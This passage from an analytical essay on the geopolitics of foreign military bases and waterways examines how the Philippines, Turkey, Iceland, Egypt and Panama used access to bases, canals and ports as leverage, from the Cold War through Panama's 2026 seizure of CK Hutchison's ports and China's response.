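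Cooley's theory fits the case well, because the agreement was a dictator's, the constitution was new and the legislature was eager to use its powers. Brown (2020), in *The Politics of Foreign Military Basing*, offers a different explanation, based partly on a detailed history of the Philippine bases. He finds that threats from abroad make hosts more willing to admit foreign forces, while low-level revolutionary threats at home make them less willing. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing and the Philippines was still fighting communist rebels, so his explanation also predicts a refusal, and the vote alone doesn't favor either theory. Later events give Brown's explanation some support, because the country's institutions changed much less than its view of China.

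### The Americans return without a lease

In 1999 the Philippine Senate approved the Visiting Forces Agreement, which sets the legal terms for American troops visiting for exercises. It provides for no bases and no rent. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh classify the relationship before 1992 as transactional and the one after 2000 as mutual defense.

In 2014, two years after China took control of Scarborough Shoal, the government of President Benigno Aquino III, Corazon Aquino's son, signed an agreement that lets American forces build and use facilities inside Philippine bases. Officials called it an executive agreement, which did not need the Senate's approval. Opponents sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the agreement in January 2016. The two governments first chose five sites and added four more in 2023, most of them in the north, toward Taiwan. The Philippines was now hosting the Americans mainly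 for protection, and so asked for less money. By early 2023 the Pentagon had set aside about $82 million for work at the first five sites, less than half of one year's rent under the 1991 treaty.

The president could also refuse on his own. In February 2020 Rodrigo Duterte gave 180 days' notice that he was ending the Visiting Forces Agreement, after Washington canceled the visa of a senator who had led his war on drugs as police chief. Senators asked the Supreme Court whether he could do this without them. Duterte suspended the notice three times. In December 2020 he said American troops would have to leave unless the United States supplied at least 20 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and two months later he said Washington would have to pay to keep the agreement. He dropped the notice in July 2021, when the American defense secretary visited Manila, and later described this as a concession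 in return for vaccines. The United States was giving vaccines to dozens of countries by then, so it is unclear how many doses the threat won.

The agreements don't settle what the Americans could do from the nine sites in a war. In *Improving Conflict-Phase Access*, Frederick, Gunness and colleagues (2023) studied how the Philippines and four other Asian countries would decide. They concluded that peacetime habits might make it easier to get permission for overflights and supplies, but that leaders would decide on any request to launch combat operations based on the particular conflict. The first consideration in their framework is whether saying yes would threaten the leader's political survival.

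## Restricting a base to win a separate dispute: Turkey and Iceland

President Duterte was practicing issue linkage when he asked for vaccines in return for keeping a military agreement. Issue linkage means using access to infrastructure to win something in an unrelated dispute. A host may prefer this to asking for more rent, especially if it wants something that money can't buy.

In the air-base example, at the rent of 100, the owner would lose 60 a year if the arrangement ended. Suppose the two countries also disagree over fishing rights that are worth 90 a year to the host but only 20 to the owner. The owner would rather give up the fishing rights than the base. If the rights were worth 80 a year to the owner, it would move the base instead. Linkage therefore suits a host that cares much more about the other dispute than the owner does.

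Restricting a base puts direct pressure only on those who want to use it, and in Turkey and Iceland they could not settle the other dispute themselves. Turkey restricted bases that the American president and military wanted, but Congress controlled the arms embargo that Turkey wanted lifted. Iceland threatened American access to a base during a dispute with Britain. Turkey had to hope that the president and military would press Congress to give way, and Iceland had to hope that the United States would press Britain.

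### Turkey answers an arms embargo

In July 1974, after a coup on Cyprus backed by Greece's military government, Turkey landed troops on the island. By the end of August they held about 40 percent of it. Because the troops had used American weapons in violation of US law, Congress halted all arms shipments to Turkey from 5 February 1975. Congress also hoped the embargo would make Turkey compromise on Cyprus, a form of issue linkage. On the day the embargo began, President Ford warned in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1975) that stopping the aid would probably make a settlement harder to negotiate.

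*NSSM 227*, a secret American policy review from August 1975 held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, describes Turkey's response. Turkey at first gave Congress time to change its mind. On 17 June it declared that the 1969 defense agreement was no longer valid, asked for talks within 30 days, and warned that it would later put American facilities under a "provisional status". On 24 July the House of Representatives voted 223 to 206 against partially lifting the embargo. Within 24 hours Turkey suspended work at American intelligence posts and a radio navigation station, placed all the American facilities under Turkish control, and began cutting the privileges of American personnel. Counts of the facilities range from 21 to 27.

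The intelligence posts were hard to replace. Time's *Turkey Eyeless in Ankara* reported that spy satellites could do much of the posts' work but could not hover over a Soviet launch site for hours to record the signals from a rocket. Stations in Ethiopia, where reception was worse, would have to receive the satellite photographs previously sent down to Turkey. American submarines armed with nuclear missiles used the navigation station to correct their positions. About 7,000 American technicians stayed in Turkey to look after the idle equipment, so the sites could reopen quickly if the two governments reached an agreement.

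Turkey did not restrict the main operations at Incirlik, an air base in the south with about 2,235 American personnel and the only refueling facilities in the eastern Mediterranean that the United States owned and controlled. Closing the base would have hurt the United States badly. Turkey said it left those operations alone because it considered Incirlik a NATO installation.

### Why Turkey held back

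The United States had supplied over 90 percent of Turkey's military equipment, including more than 95 percent of its medium tanks and about 85 percent of its aircraft. By August, Turkish crews were taking parts out of some aircraft to keep others flying. The State Department's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum* from February cited a report that senior Turkish officers believed their forces would run short of spare parts after seven to ten days of fighting with Greece. Re-equipping with French aircraft and German tanks would take several years, even if a rich, friendly state such as Libya or Iran paid. Turkey therefore also faced a long replacement time, and closing Incirlik would have made Washington less willing to resume supplies.

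The same analysts correctly predicted that Turkey would retaliate in stages. They expected it to choose sites, including intelligence posts, that were extremely valuable to the United States but contributed little directly to Turkey's own defense. They thought Turkey's leaders would do this knowing it would not solve their supply problem.

NATO money gave Turkey another reason to be careful about which bases it restricted. Turkey paid an average of 1.3 percent of the cost of the alliance's shared construction program and received 16 percent of the projects by value. A host that accepted this money was not supposed to admit some allies to a site and turn away others. The program appears to have helped fund nearly every installation that Americans used in Turkey except the intelligence posts, so Turkey could close those posts without endangering the money. Turkey also wanted to remain a full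 member of NATO while Greece, which had left the alliance's military structure over Cyprus, was only a partial one.

Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel had to act because his coalition partners and the opposition were demanding retaliation. NSSM 227 said he might look for measures that "seem more severe than they actually are". He chose restrictions that Turkey could maintain for years or lift in a day. Ford urged him at a summit in Helsinki to accept $50 million in American aid, but he refused.

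Even these limited restrictions put Washington on the defensive. "The Turks are now calling the shots," the officials wrote. They considered accepting Turkey's terms, offering a package to recover the most valuable sites, stalling, and drastically cutting the American presence. The cuts were meant to remind Turkey that it could also lose from a breakup, but Turkey might have responded by shutting the Americans out altogether. The officials recommended that Washington keep its options open until Congress voted again.

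### From the partial lifting to the 1980 agreement

On 2 October 1975 the House reversed itself by 237 votes to 176. According to The Press's *House lifts arms ban on Turkey* (1975), Turkey could now receive about $185 million of equipment ordered before the embargo, including 24 F-4 fighters. It could also buy other weapons from American companies as long as it respected the ceasefire on Cyprus. Several members who had changed sides said the embargo had failed to encourage a settlement there.

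Turkey did not reopen the intelligence posts in return. In March 1976 the two governments signed a new defense agreement. The U.S. Senate heard that under it the United States would give Turkey agreed amounts of aid over four years. Congress never approved the agreement, and the posts stayed closed.

Jimmy Carter sided with the embargo's supporters during his 1976 election campaign. Two years later he asked Congress to repeal it, although there had been little progress on Cyprus. David Zierler, a State Department historian, explains in the *Preface* to the department's documents of those years that many American officials had concluded that the embargo was seriously weakening Turkey's defenses, and therefore NATO's, and that relations with Turkey were deteriorating fast. The Senate voted for repeal by 57 to 42 and the House by 208 to 205, according to Taner (2021), *Generative Mechanisms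 of Turkish-American Defense Relations*. Carter signed the law on 26 September 1978.

Turkey then reopened some of the bases, but only for a year. As the year ran out, Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit wanted more American help with Turkey's desperate economy, according to the 1979 newspaper report *Turkey stalls on vital U.S. bases* (Papers Past). The timing favored him because the United States had just lost its listening posts in Iran to the revolution there, and Carter had to convince the Senate that he could check whether the Soviet Union was obeying SALT II, a new nuclear arms treaty.

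A lasting agreement followed in March 1980. *The Defense And Economic Cooperation Agreement* (1982), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, shows that both sides compromised. The United States regained access to 27 installations, where its own officers commanded its people and equipment, and could now station 36 aircraft at Incirlik instead of 18. As before, it needed Turkey's permission to use the sites for anything other than NATO purposes. Instead of the fixed sums promised in the 1976 agreement, Turkey got a US commitment to make "best efforts" to provide aid each year and to help with seven projects in its arms industry.

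American aid to Turkey roughly doubled, from $225 million in fiscal year 1979 to about $452 million in 1981, and the administration proposed $703.5 million for 1982. But the $250 million in military financing for 1981 was a loan, whereas before the embargo the United States had given Turkey most of its military aid as grants.

### How much the bases contributed

Cebeci (2026), in *Middle Power Agency*, regards Turkey's actions as a deliberate and successful campaign. In this account, Turkey closed the American sites but let NATO's work continue, accepted about $650 million in Soviet economic aid, and extracted first a partial lifting of the arms embargo, then the 1976 agreement, and finally the embargo's repeal.

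The timing in 1975 supports Cebeci. The House reversed its July vote ten weeks after Turkey closed the intelligence posts, with 31 more members voting to ease the embargo. The members who switched gave Cyprus as their reason, but the embargo was already failing on Cyprus in July, whereas the closures came after the July vote. The closures also strengthened Ford's argument, because he had been telling members of Congress that the intelligence posts were important even before the first vote.

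The closures explain less about the decision to lift the embargo in 1978. By then the United States had managed without the posts for three years, and Carter's officials worried mainly about the state of the Turkish forces. Their concern is supported by an index of arms deliveries from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade. The index, which Taner reproduces, measures military value instead of price, and it shows deliveries to Turkey falling from 1,279 in 1974 to 299 in 1977. GAO thought that obsolete equipment, rising prices and poor planning had harmed the Turkish forces far more than the embargo had. Still, the embargo hurt the United States by weakening an ally on the Soviet border, and it would have done so even if every listening post had stayed open.

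The American presidents' own views mattered throughout. Ford opposed the embargo before Turkey's closures, so they can't explain his position, though they may have helped change Carter's. If either president had supported the embargo, Turkey would have had to persuade Congress without his help. But the repeal would have failed if two members of the House had voted differently in 1978, so even a minor consideration could have decided the vote.

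Cebeci calls the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the decisive catalysts for Turkey's return to favor. Both came too late to explain the repeal in 1978. Iran was already in turmoil that year, but the shah did not fall until early 1979, and the invasion began that December. The two events probably explain much of the aid in the following years.

Turkey got the embargo lifted without withdrawing from Cyprus, where its troops remain. This was a considerable success, but the home state's own government also wanted the embargo to end. Using bases to remove a penalty like that is easier than using them to win something the home state wants to keep.

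### Incirlik in later disputes

The 1980 agreement still guides American work at Incirlik, according to Incirlik Air Base's *Defense and Economic Cooperation Agreement guides US Turkish partnership*. Turkey's later attempts to use its territory in disputes had mixed results.

In early 2003 the United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to invade northern Iraq. It offered $6 billion in grants, which Turkey could have used to obtain much larger loans. Turkish negotiators spent weeks pushing for more money and a say in what happened in northern Iraq. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 for the plan, but 19 abstentions left it three votes short of the required majority, so the government could not deliver the access it had bargained over. Such refusals are rare, judging by RAND's count. An American division waiting on ships off the Turkish coast went to Kuwait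 instead, and the invasion began on 20 March. Turkey opened its airspace but lost the $6 billion.

The dispute over German troops at Incirlik is a clearer test of linkage. In June 2016 the German parliament recognized the Ottoman killing of Armenians as genocide. Turkey then stopped German members of parliament from visiting the roughly 250 German troops at the base, who were flying reconnaissance and refueling missions against the Islamic State. In September the German government said publicly that the resolution was not legally binding, a concession that required Germany to give up almost nothing, and in October Turkey let a delegation in.

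Turkey tried again in May 2017, after Germany had given asylum to Turkish soldiers whom Turkey accused of supporting a failed coup. This time Germany moved its aircraft to Jordan, where its reconnaissance jets were flying again by October. The force was small and easy to move, so replacing the base took only a few months. Germany also had much less room to give way, because it could hardly trade people's right to asylum for a visit to an air base.

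In December 2019 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that Turkey could close the Incirlik air base and Kürecik, a radar station that serves NATO's missile defenses. He wanted to deter American sanctions over Turkey's purchase of Russian air-defense missiles, and the US Senate had just passed a resolution recognizing the Armenian genocide. Washington imposed sanctions on Turkey's arms-buying agency a year later, and President Biden recognized the genocide in April 2021, but Turkey closed neither site.

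Erdoğan's threat may have delayed the sanctions, but President Trump was already reluctant to impose them. Turkey also depended less on American help than it had in 1975. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey-U.S. Defense Cooperation*, by 2011 the United States no longer gave the Turkish military large annual grants, and Turkey was buying from a wider range of countries. Turkey therefore had less to lose by closing a base, though Washington also had less aid to offer in exchange for keeping it open.

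### Iceland, cod and Keflavik

Iceland has no army, and in the decades after the Second World War its economy depended mainly on fishing. Starting in 1951, American forces defended the country from an air base at Keflavik, near Reykjavik, and watched for Soviet submarines and aircraft in the North Atlantic.

Between 1952 and 1975, Iceland extended its fishing limits to 4 miles from the coast, then to 12, 50 and finally 200. British fishermen had worked these waters for centuries and wanted to stay. In the first dispute, British fish merchants refused to buy Iceland's fresh fish, and Iceland sold fish to the Soviet Union instead. In the later ones, the Royal Navy escorted British trawlers, Icelandic coastguard ships cut the wires that held the trawlers' nets, and the two countries' ships rammed each other. Iceland won all four disputes, which became known as the Cod Wars.

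Guðmundsson (2006), in *The Cod and the Cold War*, used Icelandic and British archives to examine how the disputes affected NATO. In the summer of 1958, Iceland's prime minister and foreign minister threatened that Iceland would leave NATO and expel the Americans from Keflavik if Britain sent warships inside the 12-mile limit. Britain sent them on 1 September, but Iceland stayed in NATO and did not expel the Americans.

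Icelandic ministers repeated the threat in 1960, and this time it was more alarming because one of them, Bjarni Benediktsson, had signed the NATO treaty for Iceland and was among the alliance's most dependable supporters. In September Prime Minister Ólafur Thors told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he agreed with him but could not give way, because the communists would then take over the government. The argument had some basis, as Thors had only a slim majority and several of his own members opposed a compromise.

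In early 1961 Britain accepted nearly everything that Iceland had proposed three years earlier. In return, Iceland promised that Britain could challenge any later extension of its fishing limits at the International Court of Justice. Two British ministers told the angry fishing industry that NATO's defenses in the North Atlantic mattered more than the trawlers. Guðmundsson found no sign that Washington had pressed either side hard. Britain, as a NATO member, had its own reasons to worry about losing Keflavik.

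### Whether anyone took the threats seriously

The Americans had the most to lose at Keflavik, but they avoided getting involved. When Iceland extended its fishing limit to 50 miles in 1972, Prime Minister Ólafur Jóhannesson was convinced that Washington could order the Royal Navy to leave. He pressed President Nixon for help in June 1973, when Nixon came to Iceland to meet the French president, but Nixon refused. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American representative at NATO, wanted to try harder for a settlement, but his superiors ordered him to stay out of it.

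By late summer Iceland had barred British ships from its harbors and was threatening to break off diplomatic relations. NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, then persuaded Britain to withdraw its frigates in return for talks in London. The resulting agreement let British trawlers catch 130,000 tons of cod a year for two years.

In January 1976, during the last dispute, British Prime Minister Harold Wilson and his Icelandic counterpart, Geir Hallgrímsson, discussed letting British trawlers catch 65,000 tons of fish, mostly cod, over a two-year agreement. Hallgrímsson's coalition partners rejected this. In early February Wilson and his foreign secretary, James Callaghan, told the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that Iceland was not as important to NATO as the allies claimed. The West Germans were alarmed and immediately told the Icelandic government.

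Britain had reasons for doubt. Most Icelandic politicians feared upsetting the balance of power in the North Atlantic as much as their allies did, and the two largest pro-NATO parties insisted that fishing and defense were separate issues. Iceland also had no rival bidder for the base. In May 1976 the Soviet ambassador told an Icelandic colleague that an agreement between Iceland and Britain was in everybody's interest. The colleague guessed that Moscow feared members of the Warsaw Pact might leave their alliance if Iceland left NATO.

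The danger came more from Icelandic voters, who cared much more about fish than about Soviet submarines. They might have forced the government to expel the Americans even if it did not want to. Protesters, including local leaders of the governing parties, blocked the roads to the base with cars and rocks. Iceland broke off relations with Britain on 19 February, the only such break between two NATO members during the Cold War. On 15 May about 10,000 people demonstrated against the base in Reykjavik, then a city of some 82,000.

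At a NATO meeting in Oslo at the end of May, the United States finally pressed Britain to give in. The settlement let thirty British trawlers fish inside the 200-mile limit for six months, after which they had to leave.

### The law of the sea

Guðmundsson attributes Britain's surrender mainly to international law. By mid-1976 it was clear that the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea would accept 200-mile limits, and Britain could not stop it. Britain had already claimed the oil and gas under the North Sea and expected to claim 200 miles of fishing waters. It was trying to give its trawlers more time before the rules changed. In January 1977, seven months after the settlement, Britain and its European partners declared 200-mile limits of their own. On this evidence, Iceland would have won not much later even without Keflavik.

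International law explains why Iceland eventually won, but it explains the terms less well. In January 1976 Britain was insisting on two more years of fishing, but in June it accepted six months. In between, the Law of the Sea conference made the outcome clearer, but Iceland also broke off relations with Britain, many damaged British frigates went in for repairs, and the United States intervened. These causes can't be completely separated.

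The 1961 settlement is better evidence that the base mattered. A UN conference had failed to agree on fishing limits the year before, so Britain did not yet have to accept a 12-mile limit. It accepted one anyway and said it was protecting NATO's position. But British ministers had a motive to say this, since trawler owners might forgive a concession made for Western defense more easily than a defeat.

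### The Americans leave Keflavik

Keflavik had been valuable to the United States as a place to watch the Soviet navy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had much less to watch, while Iceland still had no army and relied on the Americans for fighter aircraft, rescue helicopters and jobs. Closing the base would now have hurt Iceland more than the United States.

In 2003 the United States wanted to remove the four fighters that were Iceland's only air defense. Prime Minister Davíð Oddsson answered that if the fighters left, Iceland would end the defense agreement. President George W. Bush postponed the decision, so the old threat still had some effect. But Oddsson was threatening to expel forces he wanted to keep, and Washington was losing interest in keeping them there. In March 2006 it announced that the fighters and helicopters would leave by the end of September. Iceland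 offered to pay more of the costs, but the Americans closed the base on schedule. They remained committed to defending Iceland but no longer stationed forces there.

Incirlik was also a Cold War base, but the United States later used it in the wars in Iraq and Syria. Keflavik had no comparable second use, so Iceland's location lost value when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 made it more valuable again, and American submarine-hunting aircraft began returning to Keflavik for temporary stays.

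## Taking over a waterway or its ports: Suez and Panama

A host state may seize a canal or port instead of bargaining with its owner, because a host that can keep the ships moving can collect the fees itself. Turkey could shut the American intelligence posts in 1975, but it could not have made money by running them.

Seizure pays only if the host can run the site, keep its customers, and earn more than it loses when the owner and the home state hit back. The Suez Canal gives some numbers to try this on. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said in July 1956 that the company running the canal had taken in $100 million the year before and that Egypt had received $3 million of it. Suppose that pilots, dredging and upkeep cost $50 million a year. If Egypt took the canal and every ship kept coming, it would be better off by $47 million a year:

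100 − 50 − 3 = 47

If a quarter of the traffic left, the gain would drop to $22 million. If half left, Egypt would lose $3 million a year, because a canal with half the ships needs nearly as much dredging. These figures don't include compensation or the damage from any retaliation.

### Nasser takes the Suez Canal

The Suez Canal runs about 100 miles through Egypt and joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. The Suez Canal Company, which had built it and was run from Paris, held a concession that would expire in November 1968. The British government owned about 44 percent of the shares, and French investors owned most of the rest. By the mid-1950s about two-thirds of Western Europe's oil came through the canal.

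In 1956, Egypt was due to receive the canal for free in twelve years. On 19 July, the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for a dam on the Nile at Aswan, and Britain and the World Bank then withdrew theirs. A week later, rather than wait, Nasser nationalized the company and said the tolls would pay for the dam. He also wanted to end an arrangement that most Egyptians considered colonial. The last British troops had left their base beside the canal in June, so no foreign garrison was there to stop him.

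Nasser tried to give Britain and France little to complain about. He promised the Suez Canal Company's shareholders the last closing price on the Paris stock exchange, provided that Egypt received the company's assets. Egypt let British and French ships through even though they kept paying their tolls to the old company in London and Paris. But the company's staff faced prison if they left their jobs.

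### The pilots leave

Britain and France expected Egypt to fail at running the canal. Ships moved through the narrow channel in convoys, and each ship took on pilots who knew the canal's currents and bends. Fewer than a quarter of the company's roughly 200 pilots were Egyptian. In mid-September, with the company's encouragement, most of the foreign pilots walked out together.

Ships kept moving at close to the usual rate. The Egyptian pilots worked much longer hours, and Egypt hired replacements from Greece, Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and elsewhere. The company had been hiring more Egyptians under a 1949 agreement, so some of the people Egypt needed already knew the job. The walkout helped Nasser, since it was hard to argue afterwards that only the old company could run the canal.

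### The invasion and the pound

On 29 October Israel attacked Egypt under a secret plan with Britain and France, which then bombed Egyptian airfields and landed troops at the canal's northern end. The Egyptian army could not stop them, but Egypt blocked the canal by sinking ships in it, and Syrian troops blew up pumping stations on the Iraq Petroleum Company's pipeline. Britain, which had gone to war over its oil route, now had to buy oil from the Americas in dollars.

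Britain was short of dollars. It had promised to keep the pound at about $2.80, which meant using its reserves to buy pounds whenever other holders sold them. The reserves fell by $57 million in September, $84 million in October and $279 million in November. Britain could have asked the International Monetary Fund for help, but the United States would not support a loan until the troops left. The United States also held back emergency oil. France had arranged its own credit with the Fund in October and was under less pressure, but it could not carry on alone.

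Britain and France stopped fighting on 6 November. On 3 December Britain announced that its troops would leave, and a week later the Fund approved $1.3 billion. Egypt had survived because its enemies depended on the United States, which opposed the invasion. Mohamed Heikal, a journalist close to Nasser, later wrote that Nasser had expected the danger of an attack to be greatest at first and to shrink every week. Nasser was wrong, and he could not have counted on President Eisenhower to rescue him. If Washington had stayed neutral, Egypt might well have lost the canal, however good its pilots were.

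### What Egypt paid

A United Nations team cleared the wrecks, and the canal reopened in the spring of 1957. Egypt promised to respect the 1888 convention on free passage and to limit toll increases. In July 1958, after mediation by the World Bank, Egypt agreed to pay the old company's shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, or about $81 million. The tolls the company had collected in London and Paris counted as the first installment, and the company kept its assets outside Egypt.

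The compensation came to less than one year of the canal's 1955 revenue. With the assumed running costs, Egypt would have earned it back in under two years. Egypt then ran the canal for about a decade before war closed it again in June 1967, more than a year before the concession would have expired. Because traffic grew steadily, the extra income from those years was several times the compensation. These figures leave out the war damage, the months of lost tolls and the money that Western governments froze, so the seizure cost Egypt more than the compensation alone. Egypt also got its dam, though largely with Soviet loans.

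### Why the canal kept its value, and how it lost some

Unlike many of the manufacturers Kobrin studied, the Suez Canal Company could withhold only things that Egypt could replace. Egypt could buy dredgers and hire pilots, and the company owned none of the ships that used the canal. The canal's customers wanted the shortest route to Asia and did not much care who ran it. After a takeover, a refinery or a chip factory may depend far more on its former owner.

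Shippers could also go around the Cape of Good Hope. The voyage from the Persian Gulf to northwestern Europe was about 11,000 nautical miles by that route, compared with about 6,500 through the canal, so each tanker made fewer trips a year. When the canal closed in 1967, with the Israeli army on its east bank, there were not enough tankers to carry the same amount of oil around the Cape.

Shipowners solved this by ordering bigger tankers. Doubling a ship's length, width and depth gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so it needs less steel and fuel per ton of cargo, and its crew is hardly larger. In 1967 the canal could take loaded tankers of only about 60,000 to 70,000 tons. A 200,000-ton tanker could carry oil around the Cape about as cheaply as a much smaller ship could carry it through the canal.

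The canal reopened in June 1975, but many of the tankers built during the closure were too big to use it fully loaded. Egypt had to spend heavily on deepening it, and by 1980 it could take loaded tankers of about 150,000 tons. The closure had permanently improved the shippers' outside option. It was not the only reason tankers grew, since Japanese owners, whose oil never passed through Suez, had a tanker of more than 200,000 tons at sea before the closure. But European oil companies would have had less reason to copy them if the canal had stayed open.

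### Panama wins its canal by treaty

Panama could not take over its canal as Nasser had taken over Suez. Under a 1903 treaty, the United States governed a ten-mile-wide strip along the canal "as if it were the sovereign", with no end date, and it kept thousands of troops there.

Disorder gave Panama its strongest bargaining power. In January 1964, American students in the Canal Zone raised the US flag without Panama's beside it. Panamanian students marched in with their country's flag, which was torn in a scuffle. About 21 Panamanians and four American soldiers died in the riots that followed. Panama broke off relations with the United States, and by the end of the year President Lyndon Johnson had agreed to negotiate an entirely new treaty.

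The talks took thirteen years. General Omar Torrijos, who took power in Panama in 1968, gathered support from other Latin American governments and brought the UN Security Council to Panama City in 1973, where the United States had to veto a resolution supporting him. The canal was also easy to wreck, because its locks draw their water from an artificial lake that a broken dam could have emptied. President Carter told Americans that defending the canal against a hostile population could take 100,000 troops. After the last Senate vote, Torrijos said that his National Guard would have attacked the canal if the treaties had failed.

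Such an attack would have hurt Panama badly too, so it is hard to know how seriously to take him. The United States also had less to lose by giving way than it once did, because its aircraft carriers and the largest tankers no longer fitted through the locks. It mainly wanted to use the canal, while Panama wanted to own it, so both could get most of what they wanted.

US President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties in September 1977. One abolished the Canal Zone and gave Panama the canal at the end of 1999. It also raised Panama's yearly income from the canal from about $2 million to more than $60 million. The other treaty, which has no end date, commits both countries to keep the canal neutral and open to ships of all nations. The US Senate attached a condition that lets the United States use force in Panama to reopen the canal if it closes, but added that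 this gives no right to interfere in Panama's internal affairs. Each treaty passed by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than it needed.

The slow handover also solved the problem of running the canal. Panamanians worked alongside Americans for twenty years and gradually took over the senior jobs. By 1999 they made up nearly the whole workforce. The arrangement survived the American invasion of December 1989, which removed the dictator Manuel Noriega. Panama's canal authority added a larger set of locks, which opened in 2016.

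Egypt took control of the Suez Canal in a day, then fought a war over it. Panama did not get full control of its canal until 35 years after the 1964 riots, and it accepted a permanent American right to defend the canal. For a long time, that right seemed mostly theoretical.

### Washington wants a Hong Kong company out

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he threatened to take back the Panama Canal and said it was under Chinese influence. A Panamanian state agency runs the canal, but Panama Ports Company, a subsidiary of the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison, had operated the container ports of Balboa, at the Pacific end, and Cristóbal, at the Atlantic end, since 1997. A port operator loads and unloads ships but does not control the locks, and ships can cross the canal without stopping at either port. American officials nevertheless feared that China could use the ports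 to obstruct the canal in a crisis.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio made Panama his first foreign stop. He told President José Raúl Mulino that Chinese influence over the canal area violated the neutrality treaty and that the United States would act if nothing changed. The United States was now pressuring Panama with the right that Panama had conceded in 1977.

In March 2025 CK Hutchison agreed in principle to sell 43 ports worldwide, including the two in Panama, to a group led by the American investment firm BlackRock and the shipping line MSC. gCaptain's *CK Hutchison Seeks $1.5 Billion for Loss of Panama Assets* (2026) puts the price at more than $19 billion in cash and the Panamanian ports at about 4 percent of the deal's value, which would be roughly $760 million. The sale would have given Washington what it wanted, paid CK Hutchison, and spared Panama from having to compensate anyone.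 But BlackRock's involvement angered Beijing. CK Hutchison then invited Chinese state-owned companies to join the buyers, and the deal stalled.

Panama's Supreme Court acted first, ruling on 29 January 2026 that the concession was unconstitutional. Local 10's *Hong Kong company’s concession to operate Panama Canal ports is ruled unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the ruling followed an audit by the comptroller, which alleged irregularities in the 25-year extension granted in 2021. In CK Hutchison's *Statement from Panama Ports Company SA PPC* (2026), the subsidiary replied that the decision was inconsistent with the law that had approved its contract, on which it had relied for nearly three decades.

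On 23 February, after the ruling became final, the government ordered the occupation of both ports for "reasons of urgent social interest", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The order covered movable property as well as the land. Mulino insisted that this was not an expropriation, according to 14ymedio's *China expresa su "firme protesta" tras la pérdida de puertos en Panamá* (2026).

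Panama gave the ports to subsidiaries of Maersk and MSC for 18 months rather than try to run them itself, according to Reuters' *China Detains Panama-Flagged Ships Amid Battle over Port Control* (2026). Maersk and MSC are the two largest container lines in the world, so the new operators could bring their own ships. This matters more for a port than for a canal, because much of the cargo in ports like these only changes ships there, and a shipping line can move that business to another harbor.

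### China replies through the ship registry

China had no base near Panama and no invasion fleet like the one sent to Suez in 1956. But Panama has one of the world's two largest ship registries, which earns fees from foreign owners who sail under its flag, and most large cargo ships eventually call at Chinese ports. Chinese inspectors began detaining Panama-flagged ships in large numbers.

Lloyd's List's *No mass exodus from Panama registry yet despite China’s inspection storm* counted 92 detentions in March, 4.5 times the monthly average for 2025. The table combines its figures with those from the same publication's *Panama flag exodus accelerates as Washington threatens probe into Beijing’s crackdowns* and from a Panamanian foreign ministry statement in *Gobierno logra máxima reducción en detención de barcos en puertos de China* (Dominguez, 2026). The last column includes only cargo ships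 above 10,000 tons.

| | Panama-flagged ships detained in China | Share of inspected ships detained | Ships leaving Panama's registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly average, 2025 | about 20 | 5.9% | — |
| March 2026 | 92 | 21% | 32 (first-quarter average) |
| April | — | 35% | 78 |
| May | 140 | 37% | 180 |
| June | 64 | 25% | 264 |
| July, to the 23rd | 16 | 10% | — |

China denied singling out Panama and blamed the detentions on collisions between Panama-flagged ships and fishing vessels, according to The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships*. The timing makes that hard to believe. The detentions surged just after Panama took the ports, while Beijing was urging Panama to "correct mistakes" over the contracts, and fell sharply just before a Panamanian delegation went to China in July.

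Ships kept leaving the registry even as the detentions fell, partly because changing flags usually takes one to four weeks. But owners had also learned that a dispute between governments could hold up their ships, and Jayendu Krishna of the shipping consultancy Drewry thought the relief was temporary. According to Drewry, the Panamanian fleet's gross tonnage fell by 4.8 percent in the first half of 2026, the steepest decline since its records began in 2006. The air-base owner in the earlier example did the same when it left because of a small yearly risk of another closure.

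On 20 July Panama announced a deal with China to renew a treaty that gives its ships advantages in Chinese ports, as CR Hoy's *Panamá anuncia acuerdo marítimo con China pese a crisis por puertos* (2026) reported. Panama had not given the ports back, so China's pressure failed to reverse the seizure, though it may have worked as a warning to other countries, particularly those with Chinese-run ports on long leases.

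Maersk seems to have suffered less than Panama. Beijing summoned both new operators for talks, yet in late November Maersk agreed to buy 40 percent of a port project in Guangzhou, according to Yicai Global's *Denmark's Maersk to Buy 40% Stake in Guangzhou Port's International Terminal Project*. If China had made Maersk choose between Panama and the Chinese market, Panama might have struggled to find anyone to run its ports.

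### The claims and the position in December 2026

Panama has not settled with the former owner. Panama Ports Company is seeking at least $2 billion in one arbitration, and its parent began another in August under an investment treaty, seeking more than $1.5 billion. The two claims may overlap, but together they total more than four times the value of the ports implied by the planned sale. Panama Ports Company is also pursuing a claim against Maersk in London.

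A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by gCaptain expects the cases to take years and notes that tribunals and settlements often cut such claims heavily. Egypt offers a modest precedent. It ended a consortium's concession at the port of Damietta in 2015, a tribunal awarded damages in 2020, Egypt's top court rejected the award, and the two sides settled for part of the money. Panama will spend $3.8 million on an international law firm for the arbitration, according to La Prensa's *MEF pagará $3.8 millones a firma internacional por arbitraje con CK Hutchison* (2026).

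The July truce with China did not last. By August Beijing was urging companies to avoid Panama, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong’s CK Hutchison seeks $1.9 billion for loss of Panama assets* (2026). In early December Panamá América's *China frena el ingreso de Panamá a la Cámara Naviera Internacional* (2026) relayed a report that China was blocking Panama's entry to the International Chamber of Shipping, the main trade body for shipowners. The chamber says it has received no formal objection, and the Chinese shipowners' association denies opposing Panama. Mulino said on 4 December that China "is not playing fair or legally" and plans a firmer policy toward Beijing in the new year.

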